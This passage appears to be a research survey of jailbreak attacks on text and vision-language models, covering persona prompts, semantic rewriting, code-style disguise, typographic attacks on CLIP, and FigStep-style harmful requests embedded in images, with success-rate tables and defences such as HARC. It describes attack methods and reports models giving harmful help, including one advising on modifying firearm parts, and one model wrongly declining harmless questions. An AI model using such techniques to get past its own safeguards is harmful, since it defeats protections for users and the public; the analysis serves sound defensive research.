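In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared role-play with other disguises in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, again using text only. They measured harmfulness at the end of the user's message and refusal at the end of the chat template. The message includes any role-play instructions, so the model has already processed them when harmfulness is measured.

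They examined successful attacks of three kinds. Persona prompts assign the model a character. Semantic rewriting uses another language model to reword the request repeatedly. Code-style disguise presents the request as a programming task. In layer 27 of Llama's 32 layers, the signals looked like this:

| Attack | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Harm signal during the answer |
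|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | High | Low | High |
| Semantic rewriting | Low | High | High |
| Code-style disguise | Low | Low | Moderate |

The persona result fits the competing-objectives explanation, since the model recognises the harm but the prompt suppresses refusal. Code-style disguise looks more like mismatched generalisation, because the model can do the task without recognising that its purpose is harmful. A remedy for one failure might therefore not fix the other, though these measurements do not show which part of training caused either.

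The evidence from Qwen is less clear. Requests disguised as code again looked much like harmless ones, but persona prompts and semantic rewriting both had moderate to high signals for harm and refusal. But elsewhere, *HARC* says that rewriting pushes Qwen's harm signal below zero. The evidence that the three attacks differ clearly is therefore much stronger for Llama.

### Recognition that comes too late

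To measure the signals during an answer, Chua and colleagues averaged the hidden states over its first 32 tokens. They removed the refusal direction to get harmful answers. The harmfulness direction was the average for these harmful answers minus the average for harmless ones, and the refusal direction was the average for refusals minus the average for harmful answers.

Persona prompts and semantic rewriting produced strong harm signals once the model had begun its answer, and even code-style disguise produced a moderate one. The model therefore seems to detect harm in its own answer as it writes, including some harm it did not detect in the request.

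Chua and colleagues conclude that this recognition comes too late, because the prompt has already committed the model to answering. They cite earlier work finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Once those tokens express agreement, the model is more likely to continue than to stop and refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt used the same effect to explain why attacks that tell the model how to begin its answer succeed.

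The measurements show that the harm signal can appear without a refusal, but they don't explain why the model fails to refuse. The attacks were chosen because they succeeded, so the data would not include cases where late recognition did stop the model. Chua and colleagues also report a strong refusal signal during these answers, which is odd because they constructed the refusal direction to separate refusals from harmful answers. That direction may partly represent something other than the decision to refuse.

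### Training harm and refusal to occur together

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a training method meant to make recognition of harm lead more reliably to refusal. For each harmful request, it calculates

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal),

where p_harm and p_refusal are the cosine similarities between the hidden states and the two directions. The target, m, is 0.5. Training changes the model to make L smaller.

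Suppose a persona prompt has a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1. The loss's harm term is zero and its refusal term is 0.4, so training pushes the refusal signal up. For harmless requests, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_refusal), which penalises any positive signal. A similar loss applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer.

Training couples the two signals only indirectly, by raising both on the same harmful requests and lowering both on harmless ones. Chua and colleagues recompute the directions every 200 steps as the model changes. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were more closely aligned in the targeted layers.

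Two further terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its predictions on harmless ones close to the original model's. The trained additions have about 1% as many parameters as the model.

The table shows results before and after HARC. Lower is better except in the last row.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic rewriting | 0.470 → 0.060 | 0.748 → 0.140 |
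| Persuasion | 0.655 → 0.010 | 0.728 → 0.040 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 → 0.010 | 0.637 → 0.010 |
| Code-style disguise | 0.350 → 0.290 | 0.417 → 0.340 |
| Average of the four attacks | 0.430 → 0.092 | 0.632 → 0.133 |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 0.109 → 0.035 | 0.091 → 0.026 |
| Over-refusal on CoCoNot | 0.074 → 0.081 | 0.094 → 0.042 |
| Average capability score | 0.668 → 0.670 | 0.714 → 0.717 |

Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen. However, *HARC* calculates attack success differently from most papers. A judge model scores each answer from 1 to 5, and *HARC* subtracts 1 from the average and divides by 4. Llama's original 0.430 therefore means an average score of 2.72, not that 43% of attacks succeeded. Some of the improvement could come from answers becoming less harmful without becoming refusals.

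Ordinary training on the same refusals reduced the average to 0.157 on Llama and 0.257 on Qwen, but raised over-refusal on XSTest to 23.9% and 33.9%. HARC made the models safer without making them refuse more harmless requests on this test. It also preserved scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming, instruction following and conversation.

Tests with parts of the method removed support the coupling idea, but give less support to the measurements during the answer. On three of the attacks, training without either coupling loss gave averages of 0.233 on Llama and 0.400 on Qwen. Coupling only at the prompt reduced these to 0.120 and 0.147. Adding coupling during the answer left Llama at 0.120 and raised Qwen to 0.173, although it lowered over-refusal on XSTest for both models. Most of the protection therefore did not require training on late recognition, though late recognition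 may still be real.

HARC also lowered average attack success on larger models, from 0.618 to 0.064 on Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 on Qwen-2.5-72B. On the Qwen model, though, over-refusal on CoCoNot rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

Code-style disguise remained the hardest attack to stop on every model. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC strengthens an existing harm signal, so it helps less when that signal is weak. They suggest including disguised requests when computing the directions. The main tests left out the persona prompts used in the internal analysis, so the closest evidence that HARC protects against role-play comes from the nested-fiction attack. Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the defence, but they found that someone with access to the model's parameters could undo it with a small amount of harmful training.

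### How rewriting can succeed when refusal is active

Semantic rewriting raised Llama's refusal signal, but the model still gave harmful answers. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal depends on a single signal. It also contradicts a broader claim in *HARC* that successful attacks suppress refusal before the answer begins.

Zhao and colleagues similarly found that persuasive rewording sometimes gave harmful requests a negative harm score. The other jailbreaks they tested more often suppressed refusal while leaving the harm score high. Both studies suggest that changing how a request describes its purpose can make a model miss the harm.

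The attacks differed, however. Zhao and colleagues tested prompts built from persuasion techniques, while the rewriting attack in *HARC* repeatedly revises a request and does not necessarily use persuasion. Chua and colleagues tested the defence against persuasion but did not include it in their comparison of internal signals, so they cannot show that persuasion itself activates refusal.

The measurements also differed. Zhao and colleagues averaged a score over all layers, whereas the main comparison in *HARC* uses one layer. Persuasion did not consistently hide the harm, since Latent Guard still caught most of the successful persuasion prompts on Llama 3 and Qwen2.

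One possible explanation for the puzzle is that the refusal signal rose, but not enough to cause a refusal. Another is that the measured direction captured only part of the mechanism, since Wollschläger and colleagues found many directions that can control refusal. The direction in *HARC* also comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it could respond to features that do not determine the answer. Adding the harmfulness direction to rewritten requests would help distinguish these explanations, because a refusal would make the missing harm signal a more likely cause of the failure.

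### Text jailbreaks on vision-language models

The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies competing objectives and mismatched generalisation to both text-only and vision-language models. This is plausible because most vision-language models inherit their refusals from a language model. *JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether typed jailbreaks that work on language models also work on vision-language models.

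The JailBreakV-28K benchmark contains 20,000 inputs that combine a typed jailbreak with an image, plus 8,000 attacks that rely on the image. The 20,000 inputs come from 5,000 typed prompts, each paired in turn with a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph and a generated picture related to the request. On average, these prompts succeeded 50.5% of the time on ten open vision-language models.

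The choice of image made little difference. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, the success rate ranged from 59.9% with a blank image to 63.2% with a related picture. But Luo and colleagues attached an image in every test of the vision-language models, so their results don't show whether adding an image at all made the jailbreaks stronger or weaker.

The 50.5% figure also overstates how often a typical typed jailbreak would work. The researchers began with 89,940 prompts and kept the 5,000 that had succeeded on the largest number of text-only language models. Typed attacks were more effective than image attacks, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers did not select the image attacks this way. The figure does show that many prompts effective against language models still work after developers add an image encoder.

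Ready-made templates transferred better than persuasion from Vicuna-7B to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses Vicuna as its language model. On Vicuna, templates succeeded 92.8% of the time and persuasion 91.8%. On LLaVA, templates succeeded 62% to 65% of the time and persuasion 26% to 36%. Part of the drop may have occurred because Vicuna was one of the models used to choose the prompts. LLaVA's additional training could also have changed its response to persuasion.

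The template category combines handwritten prompts with automatically generated strings, so it has no separate success rate for role-play. *MMJailBench* (2026) is a newer test of prompt framings on multimodal models. But success rates alone can't show whether role-play leaves the harm signal intact in these models, as it seems to in text-only ones. Chua and colleagues leave extending their work to multimodal models for future research.

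## How do written words make a model misread a picture?

In a classic typographic attack, a misleading word in a picture leads the model to answer an ordinary question wrongly. Unlike the jailbreaks described so far, the attack involves no harmful request. Much of what researchers know about this error comes from studying CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. Many vision-language models, including LLaVA, use a version of CLIP as their image encoder.

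### The apple and the iPod

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained the two together on captioned pictures from the internet, so that a picture and its caption get similar numbers. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its numbers with those of a set of typed labels, such as "apple" and "iPod", and picks the label with the most similar numbers. CLIP doesn't write answers, so it can't refuse a request.

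*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to the same concept in several forms. One responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to images of the word "spider". Another responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. If a written word activates the same neurons as the thing it names, writing the word on another object might be enough to change CLIP's answer.

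The researchers tested this by putting paper labels on household items. When they labelled an apple "iPod", CLIP classified it as an iPod. It was more confident in this answer than it had been about the unlabelled apple, according to Gizmodo.

In a larger test, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The researchers wrote the same text at eight fixed places in each photograph, changing about 7% to 8% of the pixels. They then used a simple classifier trained on CLIP's internal features.

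| Text added | Intended wrong answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

The attack can work with a word that is only associated with the wrong answer, as "meow" is with cat breeds. These rates probably overstate the effect of an arbitrary word, because the researchers had searched for text that worked well.

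### How a label can outweigh the object

CLIP compares an image x with a label t by cosine similarity:

cos(x, t) = (x · t) / (‖x‖ ‖t‖).

In an invented example, each list has only two numbers. The label "clock" is (1, 0) and the label "taxi" is (0, 1). A photograph of a clock beside a blank note is (12, 5), which has length 13. Writing "taxi" on the note adds (0, 11), so the image becomes (12, 16), which has length 20.

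| Photograph | Similarity to "clock" | Similarity to "taxi" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, blank note | 12/13 = 0.92 | 5/13 = 0.38 | Clock |
| Clock, note reading "taxi" | 12/20 = 0.60 | 16/20 = 0.80 | Taxi |

The clock's number is 12 in both photographs, so the information about the clock is still there. The word has raised the "taxi" number from 5 to 16, above the clock's 12.

Real differences in similarity are much smaller, but CLIP multiplies the similarities by about 100 before converting them into percentages, so a lead of 0.02 is enough to give one label 88% and the other 12%. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) shows a real clock beside a note reading "taxi". CLIP gave "taxi" 87.6% and "clock" 12.4%.

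Soon after the iPod example appeared, others found that better-worded labels made such errors less common. If a picture shows a clock beside a note that reads "taxi", neither "clock" nor "taxi" fully describes it. Some of the error therefore comes from forcing CLIP to choose between the object and the word when its encoder has detected both.

### Can reading be separated from recognising objects?

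*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) suggests that CLIP confuses words with objects because the two often appear together. Signs, packaging and product labels usually name the thing they are attached to.

To test how closely CLIP connects written words with pictures, researchers replaced the typed labels it normally matches to photographs with images of the written class names, and used only the image encoder. CLIP matched ImageNet photographs to the right word 10.6% of the time, and photographs of places 15.6% of the time. Guessing would succeed less than 0.3% of the time, so the encoder links written words to what they mean. CLIP could also match an image of a random string of letters to the same string in type, choosing correctly from 20,000 candidates 61.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% for real words. It seems able to recognise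 letters without attaching a meaning to them, which suggests that its ability to read might be partly separable from how it represents meaning.

The researchers then trained a projection to ignore writing. A projection is a matrix that keeps some directions in CLIP's output and discards others. In the invented example, it would shrink the 11 that the word added and leave the 12 alone. On 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, the projection raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, however, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 50.4%, because the projection had also removed some of CLIP's ability to recognise objects.

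### The attention heads that carry the word

Later work traced the problem to particular attention heads. Hufe and colleagues studied the class token, an extra token that collects information from all the patches and supplies the output that CLIP compares with labels. They wrote false labels on photographs and trained two linear probes on the class token at each layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half, until the probe identified the word more than 99% of the time.

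To find the heads responsible, the researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs. For each head, they measured

T = attention to patches containing text / attention to all patches,

and summed it over the photographs. A few heads had unusually high scores. All of these were in the second half of the encoder, and the word became easy to identify only after the class token had passed them.

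A high score shows where a head gets its information, but not that the information causes the error. To test this, the researchers made the class token attend more to itself in these heads and less to the patches. The attack succeeded less often the more they did this, and doing the opposite strengthened it. They also switched off what these heads, at most 10.1% of the total, contribute to the class token. This raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs with false labels by 17 to 22 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the same kinds of photograph without labels by less than one point. Reading and object recognition therefore seem easier to separate inside the encoder than in its final output.

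These experiments don't fully cover full vision-language models. LLaVA and similar models pass the patch tokens to the language model, so information about a written word can reach the language model even if it never reaches the class token.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, tested full models as well. They sampled random directions in each head's output and calculated how much each patch contributed to them:

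contribution = A(V − F),

where A is the attention that the head gives the patch, V is the patch's projection on the direction, and F is the average projection over all patches, weighted by attention. Suppose a head gives half its attention to a patch of text with V = 4, and the rest to patches with V = 0. Then F is 2 and the text patch scores 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1. Heads whose high scores fall mostly on text are probably carrying words. When the researchers set the output of such heads to zero in the encoders of several vision-language models, the models answered more questions correctly about pictures with misleading text. This is direct evidence that the encoder contributes to the error in full models too.

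### Paired photographs with and without the word

SCAM measures how common these errors are. Nine people photographed everyday objects with an unrelated word handwritten on a sticky note beside each one. The 1,162 photographs include 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases. Westerhoff and colleagues made a second version of each photograph by painting over the writing in the colour of the note. For a third version, they digitally added the same word back onto the note.

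The first two versions differ only in the writing, so the note itself cannot explain a difference in accuracy. Each system chose between two answers, the object and the word on the note. An accuracy below 50% means the system chose the word more often than the object. Such errors may be less common in everyday use, where nobody offers the false answer as an option.

The 99 encoders lost an average of 26 percentage points with handwritten words and 36 with printed ones. The 13 encoders with the least training lost almost nothing, presumably because they had not learned to read text in images. Without them, the average loss from handwritten words would be about 30 points. Losses were greater with larger notes, and large encoders were no more resistant than small ones.

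Training data had a large effect. An encoder trained on an unfiltered collection of captioned images was still 88.7% accurate on pictures with handwritten words. An encoder of the same design scored only 71.2% when CLIP had selected its training images by how well they matched their captions. Since CLIP can read, it may have selected more pictures that contained words from their captions, which would train the encoder to rely on writing. This fits Materzyńska and colleagues' explanation.

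Westerhoff and colleagues also tested 12 full vision-language models. The table shows the percentage accuracy for some of them, with the encoder LLaVA uses in the first row.

| System | Blank note | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP encoder (ViT-L-14-336) alone | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2 | 58.0 |
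| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

### What the language model adds

All three LLaVA models use the encoder in the first row, which labelled the picture with the written word about two-thirds of the time when tested alone. The 34B model still named the object correctly 84.9% of the time, so the encoder's output must contain enough information to identify the object, and a good language model can use it.

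Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that larger language models make the attack less effective. Results for the largest LLaVA and Gemma models support this, but accuracy did not rise between the smallest and middle versions of either. LLaVA's 34B version also uses a language model from a different family, so size is not the only change. Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than LLaVA's 34B version despite having 90 billion parameters.

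Larger models' resistance to the attack does not come from poorer reading, since LLaVA's 34B version also scores higher than its smaller versions on a test of questions about text in images. It can probably read the note and still work out that the question is about the object. Earlier research on image text that hijacks a model's task found instead that models that read better were easier to mislead, so good reading alone does not protect a model.

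The encoder's contribution to the errors is harder to measure. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B with a different encoder, which lost only 25 points of accuracy when tested alone, compared with 65 for the original encoder. The new model did no better than the original LLaVA. Its accuracy fell from 89.7% to 45.5% when the note had a word on it, while the original's fell from 97.2% to 54.7%. One possible reason is that an encoder can keep a word out of its overall summary of the image but leave it in the patch tokens that LLaVA uses. The researchers tried only one small language model and did not tune the training, so a better-integrated encoder might still help.

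### Words that fit the question

Typographic attacks can be more sophisticated than a random word on a sticky note. In self-generated attacks, a vision-language model proposes the misleading text, which it can tailor to the picture. Scene-coherent attacks put the text where it looks natural, such as on a surface that could plausibly carry writing. *SceneTAP*, an attack of this kind, uses a language model to plan the words and their position. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that SceneTAP also misled models when the text was physically present in the scene.

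Lu and colleagues combined all these types in a 2026 test, giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B 200 attacked pictures from each of SCAM, SceneTAP and a self-generated set. Average accuracy was 88.9% without the misleading text and 57.1% with it. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the text raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while removing it or changing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%, so the models were mostly responding to what the words meant.

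In a second experiment, with 1,810 pictures, the researchers varied whether the words were relevant to the question. When relevant words contradicted the picture, accuracy was 10 to 12 points lower than when they matched it. Words unrelated to the question did little harm, whether or not they matched the picture. If someone asks what colour a cloth is, the word "red" is much more likely to mislead the model than the word "piano".

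How much accuracy a model loses depends heavily on the pictures. In the second experiment, which left out the self-generated attacks, replacing the misleading text with irrelevant words raised accuracy by only 6 to 8 points, nearly to its level on the original pictures. The models in both experiments date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o's small loss on SCAM suggests that newer models might resist simple labels well, but it is weaker evidence that they would resist text designed for a particular picture and question.

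### Why recognising harmful intent does not help

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a classic typographic attack, where someone else wrote the misleading words. Dai and colleagues point out that a successful jailbreak usually produces a sensible answer to the request, which is why it is dangerous, whereas a model misled by a typographic attack gives an answer that does not fit the question or picture.

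CLIP makes the same mistake even though it has no refusal training, which is the clearest evidence that the error has nothing to do with refusal.

Misleading text in a picture need not come from an attacker, so a model can't always detect it by looking for harmful intent, whether in the user's request or in whoever wrote the label. Hufe and colleagues found that the head with the highest typographic score in one encoder also responded to watermarks and copyright notices in ordinary photographs. A brand name on a reused box could mislead a model about what is inside, even if nobody meant to deceive it.

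### A dangerous object with a harmless label

Typographic attacks are harder to distinguish from jailbreaks when the misread object matters for safety. In an example from Hufe and colleagues, CLIP saw a firearm labelled "banana" and gave "banana" a probability of 96.8% and "firearm" 3.2%. When the researchers reduced the influence of the typographic heads, "firearm" rose to 75.4%.

Suppose a content moderator asks a vision-language model whether a photograph shows a weapon, and the model mistakes the weapon for a banana. The model's safety judgement is wrong, but the moderator's request is harmless. The model may have a good rule about weapons but apply it to the wrong object.

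Now suppose the user wrote the label and wants help that the model would refuse to give for a firearm. This is a jailbreak, because the user is seeking harmful help, but it could work by making the model misread the picture. Whether the request is harmful depends on what the object is, so the model cannot recognise the intent without identifying the object. Even a model that judged intent perfectly from its description of the picture would still help if that description were wrong.

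Asking the model to name the object would help tell the two failures apart. If it answers "banana", misreading is the likely cause. If it answers "firearm" and helps anyway, the failure came later, as when Qwen3-VL-8B identified a firearm and then gave advice on changing its parts. The test is imperfect because a model might identify the object when asked directly but miss it when answering another question.

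Refusal is a poor remedy when the user is innocent, for example when a medical image contains misleading text. Hufe and colleagues tested a version of CLIP specialised for skin lesions and found that misleading text reduced its accuracy by up to 22%. In some cases it classified a malignant lesion as benign. Refusing to answer would avoid false reassurance, but the patient would still have no diagnosis. The model needs to detect the conflict between the text and the lesion, and base its answer on the lesion.

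## What happens when the harmful request is written in the image?

Typographic jailbreaks got open models from 2023 to give harmful help far more often than typed requests did. In a 2026 test, however, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with requests in images much less often than with typed ones. Both results are possible because putting a request in an image can change both how well a model reads it and how likely the model is to refuse.

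### Three steps to a harmful answer

For a typographic jailbreak to succeed, the model must read the words, understand what the user wants, and not refuse. As a rough calculation,

attack success = P(reads) × P(understands, if it reads) × P(does not refuse, if it understands).

Here are four invented cases:

| Case | Reads | Understands | Does not refuse | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed request | 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% |
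| Tiny lettering in an image | 10% | 90% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Clear lettering, weak refusal | 95% | 95% | 50% | 45% |
| Clear lettering, strong refusal | 95% | 95% | 5% | 4.5% |

A typographic attack can fail because the lettering is too small for the model to read, or because the model reads the request and refuses it. Both can produce the same low attack success rate, but a model that is safe only because it cannot read the request may become less safe when it gets better at reading text in images.

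The steps are not perfectly separate. A model might refuse after recognising a single alarming word, or refuse by mistake without understanding the request at all.

### FigStep and the models of 2023

FigStep is the best-known typographic jailbreak. It rewords a harmful question as the heading of an unfinished list and puts the list in an image. The typed message is harmless and asks the model to fill in the list. A harmless equivalent would be an image headed "Ways to remove a wine stain", with numbered gaps below. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) reasoned that safety training on typed text would not cover words in an image, and that asking the model to complete a list would lead it to answer. The paper appeared at AAAI, a major AI conference, in 2025, but most of its results describe models from 2023.

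The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 500 questions on ten topics that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies restrict. They gave each question to six open models, five times in typed form and five times in FigStep form. They judged the answers by hand and counted an attack as successful if any of the five answers gave the prohibited help. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Typed question | FigStep |
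|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.4 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 45.4 | 88.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 7B | 23.8 | 82.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna 7B | 50.6 | 68.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna 13B | 83.4 | 85.2 |
| CogVLM | 8.2 | 87.0 |
| Average | 44.8 | 82.5 |

Including CogVLM exaggerates the average increase. It scored low on typed requests because it usually failed to understand questions without an image, often replying that the image lacked the information, and not because it had good safety training. Without CogVLM, the average rises from 52.1% for typed requests to 81.6% for FigStep. MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna 7B, by contrast, struggled with the image prompts, and many of its answers to FigStep were meaningless.

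Three of FigStep's ten topics are legal, financial and health advice, which many people would not consider harmful. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Seeing the Threat*, point out that one of the questions is about treating high blood pressure, which a commercial assistant would normally answer with a caution. On MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2, typed questions on these three topics already succeeded 67.3% of the time. On the other seven topics, FigStep raised attack success from 5.1% to 76.9%, so it did get past refusals that worked well on typed text.

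Counting the best of five attempts also raises the success rates. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the time. FigStep's single attempts succeeded more often than 30% of the time. On a smaller set of 50 questions, they succeeded 82% of the time on LLaVA-1.5-13B, and up to 60% of the time on CogVLM and MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2.

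To find out which part of the design mattered, Gong and colleagues tested other versions of the same 50 questions. These are the attack success rates in per cent:

| Version | LLaVA-1.5-13B | MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, typed | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| Plain question, in an image | 0 | 26 | 4 |
| All of FigStep's words, typed | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| FigStep | 92 | 90 | 82 |

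On two of the three models, a plain question was less successful as an attack when it was put in an image than when it was typed. FigStep's wording, an unfinished list, was much less effective when typed than in an image. FigStep therefore depended on combining the list with the image.

It also depended on legibility. When the researchers changed the appearance of the images, attack success fell from 72% to as low as 22% on MiniGPT-4, but only to 64% on LLaVA. They attribute the difference to how well each model recognises what is in an image. (An automated judge scored this test, and it gave lower rates than the human reviewers.)

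Gong and colleagues also plotted the final-layer hidden states of harmful and harmless questions. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the two kinds formed separate groups when typed but overlapped in FigStep form. They conclude that images bypass the safety distinctions the language model makes for text. The overlap is weak evidence that the models missed the harm, because every FigStep input includes the same typed message, which could make the hidden states more alike. The final layer also mostly reflects the word the model is about to produce.

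### FigStep on later models

FigStep was less effective on OpenAI's models. It raised attack success from 18% to 34% on GPT-4V and from 28% to 48% on GPT-4o. OpenAI had added a tool that reads text in images and checks it for harmful content, and a variant of FigStep designed to get past this tool reached 70% on GPT-4V. Much of the protection therefore seems to have come from the tool rather than from the model's own refusals.

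In *Why does weak-OOD help?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested FigStep on newer models using HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The typed requests came with a blank image. The table gives attack success in per cent.

| Model | Plain request, typed | Plain request, in an image | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5 | 5.0 | 49.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.0 | 17.0 | 42.5 |
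| GPT-4o | 2.0 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.0 | 5.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.5 | 1.5 | 23.0 |

These models refused nearly all the plain typed requests, and most also refused nearly all the plain requests in images. FigStep still got harmful help from every model, though much less often than in 2023. On a second set of requests, RedTeam-2K, putting a plain request in an image raised attack success on all six models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, it rose from 1.3% to 17.3%. The effect of using an image therefore varies with the requests, even with the same models and format.

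### When an image works less well than typing

Balakrishnan and colleagues at Cisco tested 1,000 prompts on four models, both as typed text and as plain black text on a white image. Each image came with a neutral typed instruction to follow the text in the image. They used twelve font sizes, from 6 to 28 pixels. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded at some of these sizes.

| Form | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
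|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 6 pixels | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| Image, 8 pixels | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| Image, 10 pixels | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| Image, 20 pixels | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| Image, 28 pixels | 5.7 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 46.0 |
| Typed | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |

Attack success rose steeply as the lettering grew from 6 to 10 pixels and then levelled off, so the models could probably read most of the text by then. But GPT-4o and Claude still gave harmful help far less often than with typed prompts, so difficulty reading the text is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Qwen3-VL-4B was about equally vulnerable to typed requests and requests written in images.

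The researchers also measured how closely each image matched its text, using two separate models that convert images and text into comparable lists of numbers. The distance between an image and its text is

d = ‖u − v‖, so d² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v),

where u and v are the two lists, scaled to length 1. With one of these models, the average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels, which corresponds to a rise in cosine similarity from 0.20 to 0.41. Across the twelve sizes, greater distance went with lower attack success, with correlations of −0.71 to −0.93. The smallest sizes probably account for much of this. Between 10 and 28 pixels, the distance kept falling but attack success on GPT-4o hardly changed. Distance therefore seems to indicate whether a model can read a request, but says little about whether it will refuse.

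More than half of these prompts were ready-made jailbreaks, and most of the rest came from automated attack methods, one of which adds strings of meaningless characters to a request. Prompts of this kind made up 23% of the set but accounted for about 58% of GPT-4o's drop in attack success. Their success rate fell from 76.4% when typed to 4.9% in images. Such strings exploit the way a model processes typed tokens, so putting them in an image might stop them from working. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the same prompts succeeded on Qwen3-VL-4B 71.6% of the time when typed and 72.9% in images.

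The three commercial models ran without the hosting service's guardrails, so the results mostly reflect the models' own behaviour. The judge was lenient and counted any information useful for the harmful purpose as a success, even if it came with warnings. Results also varied between runs, so the small differences between the larger font sizes probably mean little. A separate experiment with the same 20-pixel images gave different attack success rates, 6.0% on GPT-4o and 43.4% on Qwen3-VL-4B.

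### What GPT-4o did when it could read the request

As in the invented example, a low success rate at 6 pixels could mean either that the model refuses the request or that it cannot read it. Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, investigated this by making hard-to-read images more legible to the models. They chose 50 prompts that had succeeded on both GPT-4o and Claude when typed but had failed on both as degraded images. GPT-4o responded to the 6-pixel images as follows:

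| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Could not read the text | 35 | 10 |
| Refused | 10 | 28 |
| Misread the text or went off the point | 5 | 11 |
| Gave harmful help | 0 | 1 |

Once the text was readable, GPT-4o mostly refused the requests it had previously failed to read. It had given harmful help on all 50 prompts when they were typed, so it seems to have been more cautious about the same words in an image. Part of this difference could be chance, because the researchers had selected prompts that succeeded when typed and failed as images, and another attempt might have gone differently.

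Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more vulnerable when the researchers made heavily blurred images more legible. Its empty responses fell from 39 to 14, and the attack success rate rose from 0% to 28%. Mistral-Large-3's misreadings fell from 20 to 5, and the attack success rate rose from 52% to 72%. Some attacks on these two models had previously failed because the text was hard to read, rather than because the models refused.

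The researchers conclude that the changes in their experiment can weaken a model's refusals as well as affect how it reads the text. With text turned on its side, Claude's refusals fell from 27 to 19 and attack success rose from 0% to 22%. In another test, however, Mistral's refusals rose from 1 to 7 and attack success against it fell from 86% to 74%. The outcome seems to depend on the model and on how hard the original text was to read.

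### When a failed attack is not a refusal

Ren and colleagues divided answers into refusals, harmful help and a third category, "non-following", for answers that do not engage with the request. They also separated outright refusals from vague or partial ones. These are their results for FigStep, in per cent:

| Model | Outright refusal | Vague or partial refusal | Non-following | Harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
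| InternVL2.5 | 50 | 26 | 2 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 6 | 6 | 84 | 4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 8 | 42 | 2 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 18 | 22 | 0 | 60 |

Counting every answer other than a refusal as a success would give Llama 3.2 Vision a misleading attack success rate of 88%, since it gave harmful help only 4% of the time. Calling the model safe would also be misleading, because it usually failed to engage with the request. It often mistook harmless questions about text in an image for requests to identify a person and declined on privacy grounds, which looks like a refusal but doesn't reflect any recognition of the harm.

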